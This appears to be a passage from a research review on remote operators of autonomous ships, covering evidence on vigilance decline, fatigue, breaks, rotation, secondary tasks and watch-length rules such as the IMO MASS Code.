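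The longer condition in the ferry experiment lasted half an hour, a sixteenth of an eight-hour shift. That is too short to show slower changes, such as those in the longer driving and drone simulations. The participants may also have stayed interested because the simulator was new to them, whereas an operator in her second year would be used to the equipment.

The ferry also gave participants more to look at than a cargo ship on an ocean passage would. At 3 knots, it could cross the 100-metre canal in just over a minute, and then it had to dock. Even the light traffic could include several boats. In half an hour, a participant might have watched the ferry arrive many times, while an operator of six cargo ships might see six symbols move slowly across a chart.

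The time limits also reflect conditions on the canal. Twenty seconds may be realistic when a boat is already close, but the operator in the drifting-ship case has two hours to notice that the radar and the chart do not match. A delay of a few seconds that could sink the ferry might not matter to the cargo ship. The experiment is therefore more useful to a company running city ferries, although it covers only the beginning of a shift.

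### Four hours at the controls

*Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer simulation from Wuhan University of Technology in China. Six male postgraduates in navigation each completed two four-hour sessions on different days, one from 8 a.m. to noon and the other from 7 p.m. to 11 p.m. They took a simulated container ship out of the port of Yantian, sailed along the coast for two hours and returned.

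After every 25 minutes at the controls, participants went to a meeting room for five minutes of tests. They rated their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), rated their workload and took three reaction-time tests. Sleepiness rose for about the first hour and a half of the daytime session and the first two hours of the evening one, then levelled off. It averaged 2.9 by day and 4.7 in the evening.

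Participants also reacted more slowly in the evening than during the day when they had to choose between responses, averaging 533 milliseconds compared with 489. Their reactions to sounds averaged 536 milliseconds in the evening and 475 during the day. In the simplest test, which required the same response to every signal, reaction times did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

These delays are tiny by the standards of navigation. A ship travelling at 12 knots moves about 27 centimetres in the extra 44 milliseconds of the choice test. A slower average can reflect occasional long lapses, which would matter more, but the average alone can't show whether any occurred. The tests also didn't measure whether participants missed anything on the simulated sea.

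The effects of time on task were inconsistent. Reactions to sounds slowed over the evening session but became faster over the daytime one, perhaps because of practice. Workload ratings showed no clear trend in either session. Participants felt sleepier in the evening, but their hearts beat slightly faster (81 beats a minute, against 77 in the daytime). There were only six participants, so one or two who disliked working late could have produced much of the difference between the sessions.

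The session that Li and colleagues call "night-time" ended at 11 p.m., before the hours when shift workers are usually sleepiest, so the results probably understate how sleepy an operator would be at 4 a.m. Participants had probably also been awake for much longer than in the morning session, so the results can't separate the effect of time of day from that of time awake.

The students in this experiment steered the ship themselves and met an event every half hour, such as another ship, a beacon to avoid or a change in the weather, so they were not monitoring passively. They also got up and left the room eight times in four hours. An operator watching autonomous ships would have less to do and might have fewer reasons to leave her chair. She could become sleepy sooner than the students did, but we can't tell from the experiment how much sooner. The experiment would also be a poor basis for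 a two-hour limit on watches, because sleepiness had levelled off by two hours and nobody had tested whether detection was getting worse.

### What people know when the autopilot steers

*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Berlin that tested whether people knew less about a ship's situation when the autopilot steered. Sixteen students with no nautical qualifications each sailed a simulated 75-metre coastal ship along two routes in a Danish fjord, once by hand and once on autopilot.

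The researchers also varied workload. Eight students heard occasional sounds that they could ignore or cancel with a button. The other eight heard sounds more often and had harder tasks, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

The researchers froze the simulator three times on each route, hid the screen and asked the students questions. Some were about what the students had perceived, such as the number of ships nearby. Others tested whether they understood the ship's current situation, including its position and the depth of water under the keel. For the rest, the students had to look ahead and give the distance to the next waypoint and the turn they would make there.

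Students scored lower overall on autopilot than when steering by hand, and lower with the high workload than with the low one. The autopilot did not make up for the extra work, as students did worst when they had the high workload and the autopilot together. The autopilot had the clearest effect on questions about what would happen next. It had no significant effect on perception as a whole, but students using it were less accurate about how many ships were close by. That last result is uncertain because the researchers ran about 30 statistical tests, and some were likely to come out positive by chance.

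Müller-Plath and colleagues interpret the autopilot students' lower scores on the question about the next turn as a sign that they were out of the loop. The students may instead have made a reasonable choice not to track the next turn, since only those steering by hand needed to know where it was. Students on autopilot also did better on a control question about buildings on the shore, which suggests that they were still looking around but at different things. Whichever explanation is right, they would have had to work out where to turn if the autopilot had failed just before a turn.

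This could affect a remote operator from the first few minutes of her watch. Each route took about 23 minutes at the recommended speeds, and the researchers did not report a decline along the way. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of handing over the steering, not of a long shift. It can't test underload either, because even the students with the lower workload had to respond to sounds and knew that questions were coming. Müller-Plath and colleagues note that students could prepare for the questions once they had heard them, so awareness on a real ship might be worse.

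The students' inexperience may matter less than it seems. In earlier research, Müller-Plath and colleagues found no systematic differences between students and professional officers, and in the Trondheim experiment, navigators and gamers took over about equally quickly. But sailing between marked waypoints and steering a small ferry with a joystick may not require much seamanship. Experience could still help a master mariner recognise that a satellite position is wrong, which neither experiment tested.

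### Reports from ferries and shore centres

Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *From captain to button-presser*, interviewed five operators whose ferries had recently received automated navigation systems. The operators felt they had moved into a backup role, pressing a button to start the automation and stepping in to stop it when something went wrong. The researchers linked this change to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and friction within the organisation.

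These five people had used the automation at work, with passengers and schedules, so their accounts reflect real working conditions that a simulator lacks. But they were on board, where they could look out of a window and feel the ship move. A remote operator could do neither, and so might become bored more easily. A sample of five is enough to show that boredom happens but too small to show how common it is. The five also couldn't report problems they failed to notice, and someone who finds a job boring may still do it well.

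Man and Persson (2026), who work for the engineering company ABB, collected a wider range of accounts for *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*. They visited ferries and shore centres in the Nordic region. Their study included 44 maritime professionals, 27 with backgrounds in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work.

Participants frequently named declining vigilance, mind wandering and being out of the loop as risks of remote monitoring. Man and Persson connect this to short, repetitive routes, where operators have little to respond to during crossings of 10 to 30 minutes. They call the result a "boredom vigilance paradox", in which operators must be ready to act while the calm routine encourages them to disengage.

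They credit that idea to earlier research, so the interviews are not entirely independent evidence for it. Professionals who have heard boredom discussed in training or at conferences may mention it when asked about the risks of remote work. Their concern still deserves to be taken seriously, particularly if they have worked in a shore centre. But Man and Persson did not measure whether anyone's detection had declined, and much of what participants said concerned a job that does not fully exist yet.

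Some of the same fieldwork suggests that operators could have too much to do. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half its alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, engineers described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. One shore centre had up to 13 screens at a workstation. An operator there might spend a shift dismissing false alarms, which would keep her busy but not help her notice an error in a ship's position that set off no alarm.

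Participants also described information that would not reach the shore. Engineers on board said they sometimes recognised a developing fault from an unusual sound or smell before it triggered an alarm. A remote operator who receives only sensor readings may miss that fault however closely she watches, and her company would be wrong to blame her attention.

One ferry operator planned for two navigators and an engineer to supervise four to six vessels, or two to three vessels per navigator, compared with six in the MUNIN plan. At another centre, when one operator is dealing with an emergency, a backup takes over the rest of the fleet. Participants thought this might become fragile with more ships. The backup would also be taking over ships she had not been following closely, so she could be as poorly informed as an operator taking over from the automation.

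### How much of the evidence measures detection?

None of the studies described so far in this section measured whether remote operators miss more unannounced problems late in a watch than early in it. The Trondheim and Wuhan experiments measured responses, but much of what they found about attention came from interviews or tests away from the simulator. The Berlin experiment measured what people knew at selected moments. The ferry interviews and the Nordic fieldwork recorded people's experiences and expectations.

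Other research has focused on what operators do once they know about a problem. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a sea trial in which five participants took control of a real vessel from shore. The researchers asked them to imagine being a captain responsible for ten ferries and to step in after the system had detected an anomaly on one of them. The trial was useful for testing a handover on the water, but it did not test sustained vigilance because the participants did not have to monitor the ferries through an uneventful period first.

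In Japan, Maehata, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) used a ship-handling simulator to study how people make decisions when monitoring several vessels remotely (*遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究*). The thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* varied the number of ships, dividing 13 participants into groups that watched one, three or six. A typical group had only four or five people, too few to settle how many ships one operator can handle.

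Some estimates come from expert judgement rather than operators' performance. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* used expert knowledge to estimate how long someone would need to take control of an ocean-going ship safely. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, used interviews and methods for predicting errors to guide the design of shore centres before the systems exist, since designers can't wait for accidents to reveal problems. But if several experts predict that operators will lose vigilance, they may agree only because they have read the same research on radar observers and pilots.

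*Behind the eyes* reports a lookout experiment in which seafarers in Liverpool searched for a target over a 30-minute period, but on a simulated bridge rather than in a shore centre. Evidence for a decline in detection among remote operators still comes mainly from studies of laboratory tasks, drones and cars.

A company could test for the decline directly by running eight-hour simulated watches in which an operator monitors six ships. Each watch would include two position errors that trigger no alarm, one early and one late, at times the operator could not predict. Telling an 85% detection rate from a 70% one would take about 120 watches, by the calculation used earlier. Twelve operators could complete them in ten shifts each, or two working weeks. The company should also record how long each error went unnoticed.

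A two-week trial would be much longer than any of the experiments described here, but still short compared with a career of quiet shifts. The operators would also soon learn to expect an error or two on every watch, so the trial would probably overstate how vigilant they would be at work.

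## How long should a watch last, and what do breaks and rotation restore?

A company can limit how long an operator watches the screens without a break, how long her shift lasts, and how little time she has off between shifts. These limits address different problems, although people often discuss all three as "watch length". Limits on continuous watching are meant to reduce the vigilance decrement and passive fatigue, which can set in within an hour. Limits on shift length are meant to reduce the tiredness that builds up over a working day. Time off between shifts is mainly for sleep. An operator who slept well and is only two hours into a short shift may still have been at the screens for too long without a break.

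Shorter shifts would do little to prevent the decline in detection, because most of it occurs in the first half-hour of a watch. Breaks are more promising if they restore detection performance.

### How much does a break restore?

Mackworth's clock-watchers returned to their starting level after half an hour's rest. Later researchers have mostly tested much shorter breaks in much faster tasks. In the larger of the two experiments in *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), 521 students watched small ovals flash up every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when one appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. After three and a half minutes, some students rested for 1 minute 46 seconds, while others did a different task or carried on with the ovals. Everyone then did the original task for another 1 minute 46 seconds.

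The table compares the periods just before and just after the interval. Sensitivity is A′, a measure related to d′, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

| Activity during the interval | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
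| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Only rest clearly improved sensitivity. It returned the students to at least their starting level, since the average for all groups in the first period was 0.900. Speed recovered much less. Responses had slowed by about 49 milliseconds before the interval, and rest reversed only about a quarter of that.

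The students who rested saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell suggest that a break of unknown length may not be restful, because people spend it waiting for the task to resume. If that is right, an operator on call in the lounge may recover less than one who knows she has half an hour off.

Breaks have had less consistent effects in longer tasks. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, about 30 people did a vigilance task for 40 minutes, with a break after the first 30. Their sensitivity in the last ten minutes was still lower than in the first ten, and not reliably higher than just before the break. Klein and Feltmate mention an early experiment in which an interruption after 40 minutes did improve response times.

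What people do while resting may not matter much. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a pooled analysis of five vigilance experiments that found no clear advantage in looking at pictures of nature. How best to time and structure breaks is still an open question.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Helton and Russell followed their students for less than two minutes after the interval, and the 40-minute study followed people for ten minutes. These experiments are far too short to show whether the fifth break of a night shift works as well as the first, which a shipping company would want to know.

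### Are brief diversions enough?

If a few seconds of another activity could prevent the decline, a company would need almost no relief staff. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that people lose track of a goal when they pursue it for too long, and that briefly dropping the goal refreshes it. They tested this by giving 84 people a repetitive 50-minute computer task. According to the University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*, one group memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond when one appeared on the screen, which happened twice. That group's performance did not decline.

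Performance did decline in the other three groups. One did only the main task, one memorised digits that never appeared, and one saw the digits but was told to ignore them. People therefore seemed to benefit only when they had to switch to another goal and back, not when something merely interrupted them on the screen.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (Helton and Russell, 2012), found no such benefit. Its 498 participants did a visual vigilance task with brief task switches, with cues unrelated to the task, or with neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts in every group. The statistical analysis also gave substantial support for there being no difference between the groups, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find one. Ariga and Lleras had only about 21 people in each group, so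 their result could be largely due to chance. The two experiments may also have used tasks that interruptions affect differently. Either way, a company shouldn't rely on two short diversions an hour in place of a break.

Longer changes of task have done better. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, interrupted a vigilance task with either a rest or a different, demanding visual task. Both interruptions reduced the slowing of responses, and accuracy was the same in all groups. People rated the inserted task as harder work but less boring than the vigilance task. In *Rest is best*, the students who spent the interval remembering positions also slowed down less than those who carried on, so the two studies conflict less than they may seem to.

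In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) tested two kinds of break. Forty-five students pressed a key for every digit except 3, with a new digit every 1.15 seconds. Halfway through the half-hour session, some watched a three-minute landscape film, some did a different task for three minutes, and the rest continued without a break. Accuracy fell only in the group that had no break. Compared directly with that group, switching tasks had a statistically significant advantage, while resting had a similar advantage that was not significant. With 13 to 17 people per group, this is little evidence about which break is better.

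Chen and colleagues then fitted a model that separates how quickly people gather evidence from how much they require before deciding. When the digit was a 3, students who had rested gathered evidence as quickly as before. Those who had switched tasks gathered it more slowly but maintained their accuracy by requiring more of it.

Neither kind of break stopped the students' minds from wandering more as the session went on. The breaks improved accuracy only when students said they were concentrating. An operator whose mind wanders after a break may therefore do no better than one who took no break.

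### What rotation costs in lost context

Rotation moves an operator to another job instead of giving her a break. Moving her from six quiet ships to six other quiet ships probably helps little, because the task is nearly the same. Reviewing voyage plans or maintenance records would be a bigger change, but the evidence that a less similar task restores more is thin. Helton and Russell correctly predicted that remembering letters would do the least harm of their three substitute tasks, because it has the least in common with judging positions, but a random guess would have been right one time in three.

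Each change of operator also loses information. On the MUNIN round, an operator needs an hour to see all six ships, so if she rotates every hour, she never sees the same ship twice in one spell at the desk. An operator who stayed for three hours might notice that the drifting ship's radar mismatch had grown since her last visit. If three operators stayed for an hour each, each would see the mismatch only once and might mistake it for clutter.

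A new operator might also question something her predecessor had got used to, though none of the relieving officers on the Royal Majesty did. This helps only if she checks the position independently, which takes time. Companies could reduce the loss of context by having the display plot each ship's mismatch over the past day, so that she can see a trend that began before she arrived.

A ten-minute spell would avoid much of the decline seen in laboratories, but the operator would have time to check only one ship. In two hours she could check every ship twice, but by then her detection rate might have fallen and levelled off.

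### Shift length and time of day

Breaks do not replace sleep, and an operator who takes half an hour off at four in the morning may come back as sleepy as when she left. The students in Li and colleagues' study already felt sleepier in the evening. In shift work generally, accidents tend to become more likely at night and as shifts run well beyond eight hours, though much of that evidence comes from physical work in industry.

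Twelve-hour shifts would reduce the number of shift changes from three a day to two, so less context would be lost at handovers. They would not reduce the number of operators needed if everyone still worked the same number of hours a year. A company could instead avoid night work by passing ships between three centres around the world, as the MUNIN researchers suggested. That would take about the same number of operators, but control of every ship would move between continents three times a day.

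### What do existing rules limit?

The rules on seafarers' rest hours mainly protect sleep. Since amendments in 2010, the STCW Code on training, certification and watchkeeping, set by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has required at least ten hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, with some exceptions. Seafarers may split the daily rest into two periods, one of them at least six hours long. This leaves up to 14 hours a day for work, and these rules do not limit how much of that time a person can spend at a screen without a break.

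The European Union's 2015 airport security rules take the opposite approach. Screeners should not normally examine X-ray images of baggage for more than 20 minutes continuously, and must then stop for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, and it does not cover sleep or the length of the shift.

The evidence that vigilance declines during this work is weaker than such a precise limit might suggest. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who worked at their own pace and showed only limited signs of decline. Radiologists reading mammograms mostly improved over time. Both groups could look at an image for as long as they needed, as a ship operator can with a radar picture, but they also had a constant supply of new images, which the operator doesn't have.

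The EU's 2017 rules require organisations that employ air traffic controllers to set their own maximum time on duty without a break, ratio of duty to breaks, maximum shift length and minimum rest periods, including after night work. The rules cover all three limits while allowing busy and quiet airports to use different rosters.

### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the first international code for autonomous ships, contains none of these numbers. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships. The code is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should". Chapter 14 covers manning, training and watchkeeping, including for remote operators.

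Under the chapter, there should be enough operators to avoid fatigue, and staffing should allow "sufficient hours of rest". The chapter refers to the STCW rest provisions as something to take into account. It also allows the ship's flag state, the country where the ship is registered, to treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the bridge, so seafarers' watchkeeping rules may apply there. A footnote on the effects of fatigue cites IMO's *Guidelines on fatigue*, which date from 2018, before any of the centres described earlier had begun commercial work.

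A company seeking approval should submit a summary of which tasks people will do and which the automation will do, with enough detail for the flag state to evaluate the operators' expected workload. The code sets no upper or lower limit on workload, so neither overload nor underload is in itself a reason for refusal. It also doesn't cap the number of ships per operator, although a flag state may have to review its approval when a centre approved for one ship takes on a second.

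The code sets no maximum time at the screen, no maximum shift and no schedule of breaks. Its nearest provision is that watchkeeping duties should be designed to "maintain operational attentiveness", which it does not define. One flag state could take this to require a break every hour, while another could accept an hourly round of checks for eight hours.

The IMO is more specific about changes of operator. Before taking responsibility for a watch, a remote operator should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship. Control of a ship must never be available from two places at once, and every centre that operates the ship needs a certificate for it. A company that rotated operators every hour, or passed ships between continents, would have to show that it could meet these conditions at each change.

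A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, and every flag state that has issued a manning document for a ship in the plan must approve it. If one operator's six ships fly three flags, three governments have to accept the same roster, and the strictest could end up setting the watch length for all six.

| Rules | Time at the screen | Length of shift | Rest between shifts |
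|---|---|---|---|
| STCW Code, as amended in 2010 | No limit in the rest-hour rules | Limited only by required rest | 10 hours in 24, 77 hours in 7 days |
| EU airport screening, 2015 | Normally 20 minutes, then 10 minutes off | Not set | Not set |
| EU air traffic control, 2017 | Employer must set | Employer must set | Employer must set |
| IMO MASS Code, 2026 | Not set | Not set | "Sufficient" |

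The MASS Code sets no numerical limits on watches and doesn't require employers to set their own. There is a case for omitting the numbers, because a city ferry and an ocean-going cargo ship make different demands, and the experiments on breaks don't point to a single best interval. But a regulator can leave the choice to employers and still require each of them to fix a limit, as the European rules for air traffic control do.

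More detailed rules could come from elsewhere. A draft paper published by the Council of the EU notes that the IMO's safety committee has left labour and social issues affecting remote operators to the International Labour Organization. The rules for seafarers may also change, since IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) covers a review of the STCW Convention and an exercise on the provisions for fatigue and hours of rest. Under the UK government's *RO Competency Tables*, remote operators should be able to identify what affects their concentration, alertness and fatigue, but this is of limited use if the roster leaves them nobody to hand over to.

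### What breaks cost on a roster

A desk staffed around the clock needs three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. If each operator works 220 shifts a year, the desk needs about five people. Breaks raise that number. If operators take 30 minutes off after every 60 minutes of watching, they are at the desk for two-thirds of each shift, so the desk needs about 7.5 people.

| Pattern | Share of shift at the screen | People per desk | Changes of operator per day |
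|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 100% | 5.0 | 3 |
| 2 hours on, 30 minutes off | 80% | 6.2 | 12 |
| 60 minutes on, 30 minutes off | 67% | 7.5 | 24 |
| 20 minutes on, 10 minutes off | 67% | 7.5 | 72 |
| 30 minutes on, 30 minutes off | 50% | 10.0 | 48 |

The airport pattern of 20 minutes on and ten off needs no more people than the hourly pattern, but it requires three times as many changes of operator. That would suit ships badly, because an incoming operator needs to know what happened before the change, whereas a baggage screener can judge a suitcase without knowing about the previous one. If every change took five minutes of overlap, the hourly pattern would use two hours of extra staff time a day and the airport pattern would use six.

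The figure of 7.5 also assumes that desks share relief staff. Three people can cover two desks, with one always on a break. A centre with a single desk would need two people on every shift, or ten in total, unless a qualified supervisor or engineer can fill in.

The MUNIN plan provided one relief operator for every 30 ships, or five desks. If that person only covered breaks, six people could rotate through the five desks, each taking 30 minutes off after two and a half hours. This would take about six people per desk. It would let operators eat and rest, but each spell at the screen would be several times longer than the half-hour in which most declines in vigilance occur in laboratory studies.

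A company willing to pay for more operators could assign fewer ships to each desk instead of adding breaks. For 12 ships, 15 people could staff two desks of six ships with hourly breaks, or three desks of four ships with no breaks. With four ships, the MUNIN round takes 40 minutes instead of an hour, so the operator would check the drifting ship three times instead of twice in the two hours before it reaches the shoal.

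Suppose breaks keep an operator's detection rate at 85% per check, and without them it falls to 70%, as in the earlier example. If the checks are independent, two checks at 85% would find the error about 98% of the time and three checks at 70% about 97% of the time, so the two rosters would be almost equally effective.

Both figures are probably too high, because an operator who has overlooked a mismatch once is likely to overlook it again. Hourly changes would help, since someone else would make the second check. But the calculation assumes that every break throughout the night restores the operator completely, which no experiment has shown. An operator who works without breaks would also have even less to do when watching only four ships.

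## Can added tasks keep an operator's attention on the ship?

A company that thinks its operators have too little to do could give them extra tasks instead of extra breaks. It could ask them to report regularly on the ships, scan the screens in a set order, or do something unrelated, such as answer quiz questions. It could also let them control the ships for part of the watch, or insert simulated faults for them to find. The theories of why detection declines lead to different predictions about whether such tasks would help.

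### Reports and scanning patterns

*Behind the eyes of a watchkeeping officer* (Bury, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Liverpool John Moores University experiment that tested a reporting duty on 60 seafarers in a ship-bridge simulator. Participants watched the open sea in 30-minute exercises, pressed a button when they saw a ship and pointed to where it was. A single ship came over the horizon on a collision course and showed up poorly on radar. Participants did not know it was the only one. One group had only this task, while the other also made a spoken report every three minutes.

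Bury and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps sustain attention. They expected the reports to distract people from the lookout, but brain activity fell less in the reporting group, and they found no evidence that this group was worse at spotting the ship. They conclude that watchkeepers need something to do. However, they give no detection figures, and people with more brain activity don't necessarily spot more ships.

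*The Role of the Prefrontal Cortex and Functional Connectivity during Maritime Operations* (Fan, Blanco‐Davis and colleagues, 2020) does give figures for 40 participants, half of whom made reports, in what appears to be the same experiment. Each watch ended when the participant spotted the ship, after almost 20 minutes on average, so the researchers measured the ship's distance at that moment instead of a detection rate. They also measured its distance when participants changed course to avoid it.

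| Group | Distance when spotted (nautical miles) | Distance at course change (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no reports | 4.94 | 3.41 |
| Experienced, with reports | 4.60 | 2.10 |
| Inexperienced, no reports | 4.57 | 1.90 |
| Inexperienced, with reports | 4.45 | 1.80 |

People who made reports spotted the ship when it was about 0.2 miles closer, on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.50). With only 20 people in each group, though, the results are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.9 miles. If the ships were closing almost head-on at 35 to 40 knots, a difference of 0.9 miles would delay detection by about a minute and a half.

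Reporting may have caused more delay after the ship came into view. Experienced seafarers who made reports let it come 1.3 miles closer before changing course than those who did not, a difference of about two minutes at the same speed. Across all participants, the effect of reporting on this distance was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Fan and Yang (2023), in *Towards objective human performance measurement for maritime safety*, nevertheless attribute the smaller gap between experienced and inexperienced seafarers to the distraction of reporting. A sensible precaution would be to let operators stop making routine reports as soon as they find a problem.

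The brain measurements are harder to interpret than Bury and colleagues' account suggests. In Fan and colleagues' data, average activity was reliably higher in the reporting group only after participants had spotted the ship. Even that difference may come from head movements, because people who made reports kept looking down at the chart display. During the watch, the links between neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex weakened only in the group that made no reports. But the reporting group had fewer links overall near the end of the watch, and people with more links tended to spot the ship from farther away.

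The content of an operator's reports may matter more than their frequency. The Liverpool participants read out their own ship's position from an electronic chart. An operator doing the same for the drifting ship would read out a position that matched the plan while the ship approached the shoal. If she had to report the distance to the island from both the radar and the chart, she would be making the comparison that reveals the error.

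Two air traffic control experiments tested added tasks that used the same display as the monitoring. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but Demanding*, cite one in which people clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace, which prevented the vigilance decrement. *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* describes the other, in which eight people monitored a fully automated system and answered questions about the traffic. The questions reduced the surge in workload just after the automation failed, but did not clearly make the participants' manual control safer or more efficient.

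Bury and colleagues suggest that on a long, quiet watch, an officer should search the bridge equipment and the view outside in a set pattern, and they advise against filling the time with chart corrections or other paperwork. Their university now teaches trainee officers two such patterns. They report no test of whether the patterns improve detection, and a practised officer could complete one by habit without taking much in. The same is true of the MUNIN round.

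The Nautical Institute's *WATCHOUT* warns watchkeepers not to let distractions draw their attention from what is happening outside the ship, "even if they are work related". The Liverpool advice is compatible with this warning only if the added duty keeps watchkeepers looking at what they are supposed to be watching.

### Quiz questions and other unrelated tasks

Mishler and Chen compared questions about the road with unrelated questions. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and participants had to press the space bar when one crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 cars did. One group had no other task. Another answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The rest answered eight questions about their surroundings, such as whether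 the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

The group asked general-knowledge questions missed 2.0% of the hazards, compared with 5.5% in each of the other groups. The difference was clearest in the second half of the drive. False alarms did not differ reliably between the groups. Responses slowed by nearly a tenth of a second over the drive, and neither kind of question prevented this.

Mishler and Chen suggest that both kinds of question made people more engaged, but that the road questions also made them look for objects at the roadside when they needed to watch the oncoming cars. This distraction would have cancelled the benefit. If they are right, a task about the ship an operator is monitoring can still distract her from what she needs to watch. Asking her to confirm the ship's fuel level would do this, but asking her to compare the radar with the chart would not.

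Such a large effect is surprising from eight questions that each lasted only seconds. Helton and Russell found no benefit from similarly brief diversions in their experiment with 498 people. Mishler and Chen's detection task also had a hazard every 40 seconds, so participants never waited long for one. A company should want to see the result repeated, preferably with much rarer hazards, before building a quiz into its displays.

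Earlier studies disagree on whether secondary tasks help. In driving simulators, people drove better on long, monotonous routes when they had an occasional conversation by voice link, answered trivia questions or played a word-association game. In laboratory tasks, having to remember words or positions while watching for signals made the vigilance decrement worse. In Mishler and Chen's reading, the helpful tasks were mostly brief, occasional and separate from the moments when people had to detect something, while the harmful ones were continuous and took up working memory.

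The US Army tested a continuous secondary task over a much longer period. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 soldiers complete two four-hour sessions in a drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map and pressed a key when a symbol changed or a hostile one appeared. Events occurred 4 times a minute for two hours and 19 times a minute for the other two, with a 15-minute break between the halves.

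No participant had a countermeasure in the first session. When events were infrequent, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first quarter-hour to 88% in the second, then dropped to roughly 80% and stayed there. When events were frequent, accuracy averaged about 91% and did not reliably decline.

For the second session, the researchers divided the soldiers into three groups. One group also had to steer the drone's camera by hand to keep it on a target. Another received five minutes of bright blue-green light from a device on a visor before the session and again during the break. The third had neither. When events were infrequent, accuracy changed over time differently across the groups, but no individual comparison was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Response times did not differ reliably either.

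Delays during the COVID-19 pandemic left two of the groups with five people each and one with ten, and Kelley and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The experiment therefore gives a company no reason to adopt or rule out either countermeasure. Mishler and Chen's pattern also suggests avoiding continuous tasks such as steering a camera without pause.

Operators may take up unrelated tasks whether or not a company provides them, as participants did in the MIT drone study. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, cite studies in which drivers of partially automated cars looked away from the road or used their phones more. An approved activity that stops when an alarm sounds could be safer than secret phone use, but nobody has compared the two in a remote operations centre.

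### Returning control to the operator

An operator who steers a ship for part of her watch has a reason to know where it is. In the Berlin experiment described earlier, students steering by hand knew more about what would happen next than students using autopilot. It would be more useful for a company to know whether a period of manual work improves monitoring after the automation takes over again.

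Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments. In three half-hour sessions, automation monitored the engine gauges while participants did the other tasks by hand. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few of the automation's failures took over. For comparison, others left the gauges to the automation throughout.

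All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterward than before. The benefit lasted into later periods of automation, but the experiment ended at most 40 minutes after the manual work, so it does not show how often an operator on an eight-hour watch would need to repeat it.

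Much of the benefit may have come from the fact that participants took back manual control of the same task they later supervised. While working by hand, they had to deal with every malfunction, not only those the automation missed. If malfunctions came as often as in the team's 1992 experiment, that meant 16 in ten minutes. This gave participants practice at detecting malfunctions and a vivid reminder that they happen. Ten minutes with a joystick would not give a ship operator either of these. A closer equivalent would be working out the ship's position from radar and depth soundings, without the satellite receiver, and then comparing the result with the receiver's.

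Manual control can hide a problem. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* compared how quickly pilots noticed icing on the aircraft and an engine failure when flying by hand and with automation. They noticed the icing slightly sooner by hand, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the difference for the engine failure was not significant. Some pilots flying by hand noticed a problem late, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realising. A ship operator might likewise keep steering against an unexpected current without asking where it came from. Pilots flying by hand noticed problems mostly through the aircraft's movements or the feel of the controls, cues that an operator ashore may not have.

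When an operator monitors six ships, steering one manually also takes her attention from the other five. Ten minutes of steering an hour would use up the time that the MUNIN round allows for one ship. Rotating the manual work among the ships would give each a turn every six hours and help the operator keep up skills that she would otherwise lose. The company would have to do this in open water, since every change between automatic and manual control is a chance for error.

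The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much it does when, for example, the operator's performance drops or workload becomes too high. A trigger based on performance is difficult to use on a quiet watch because a ship operator may have nothing to detect for months. In the 1996 experiment, there were enough failures for the researchers to identify which participants were missing them.

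### Inserted test events

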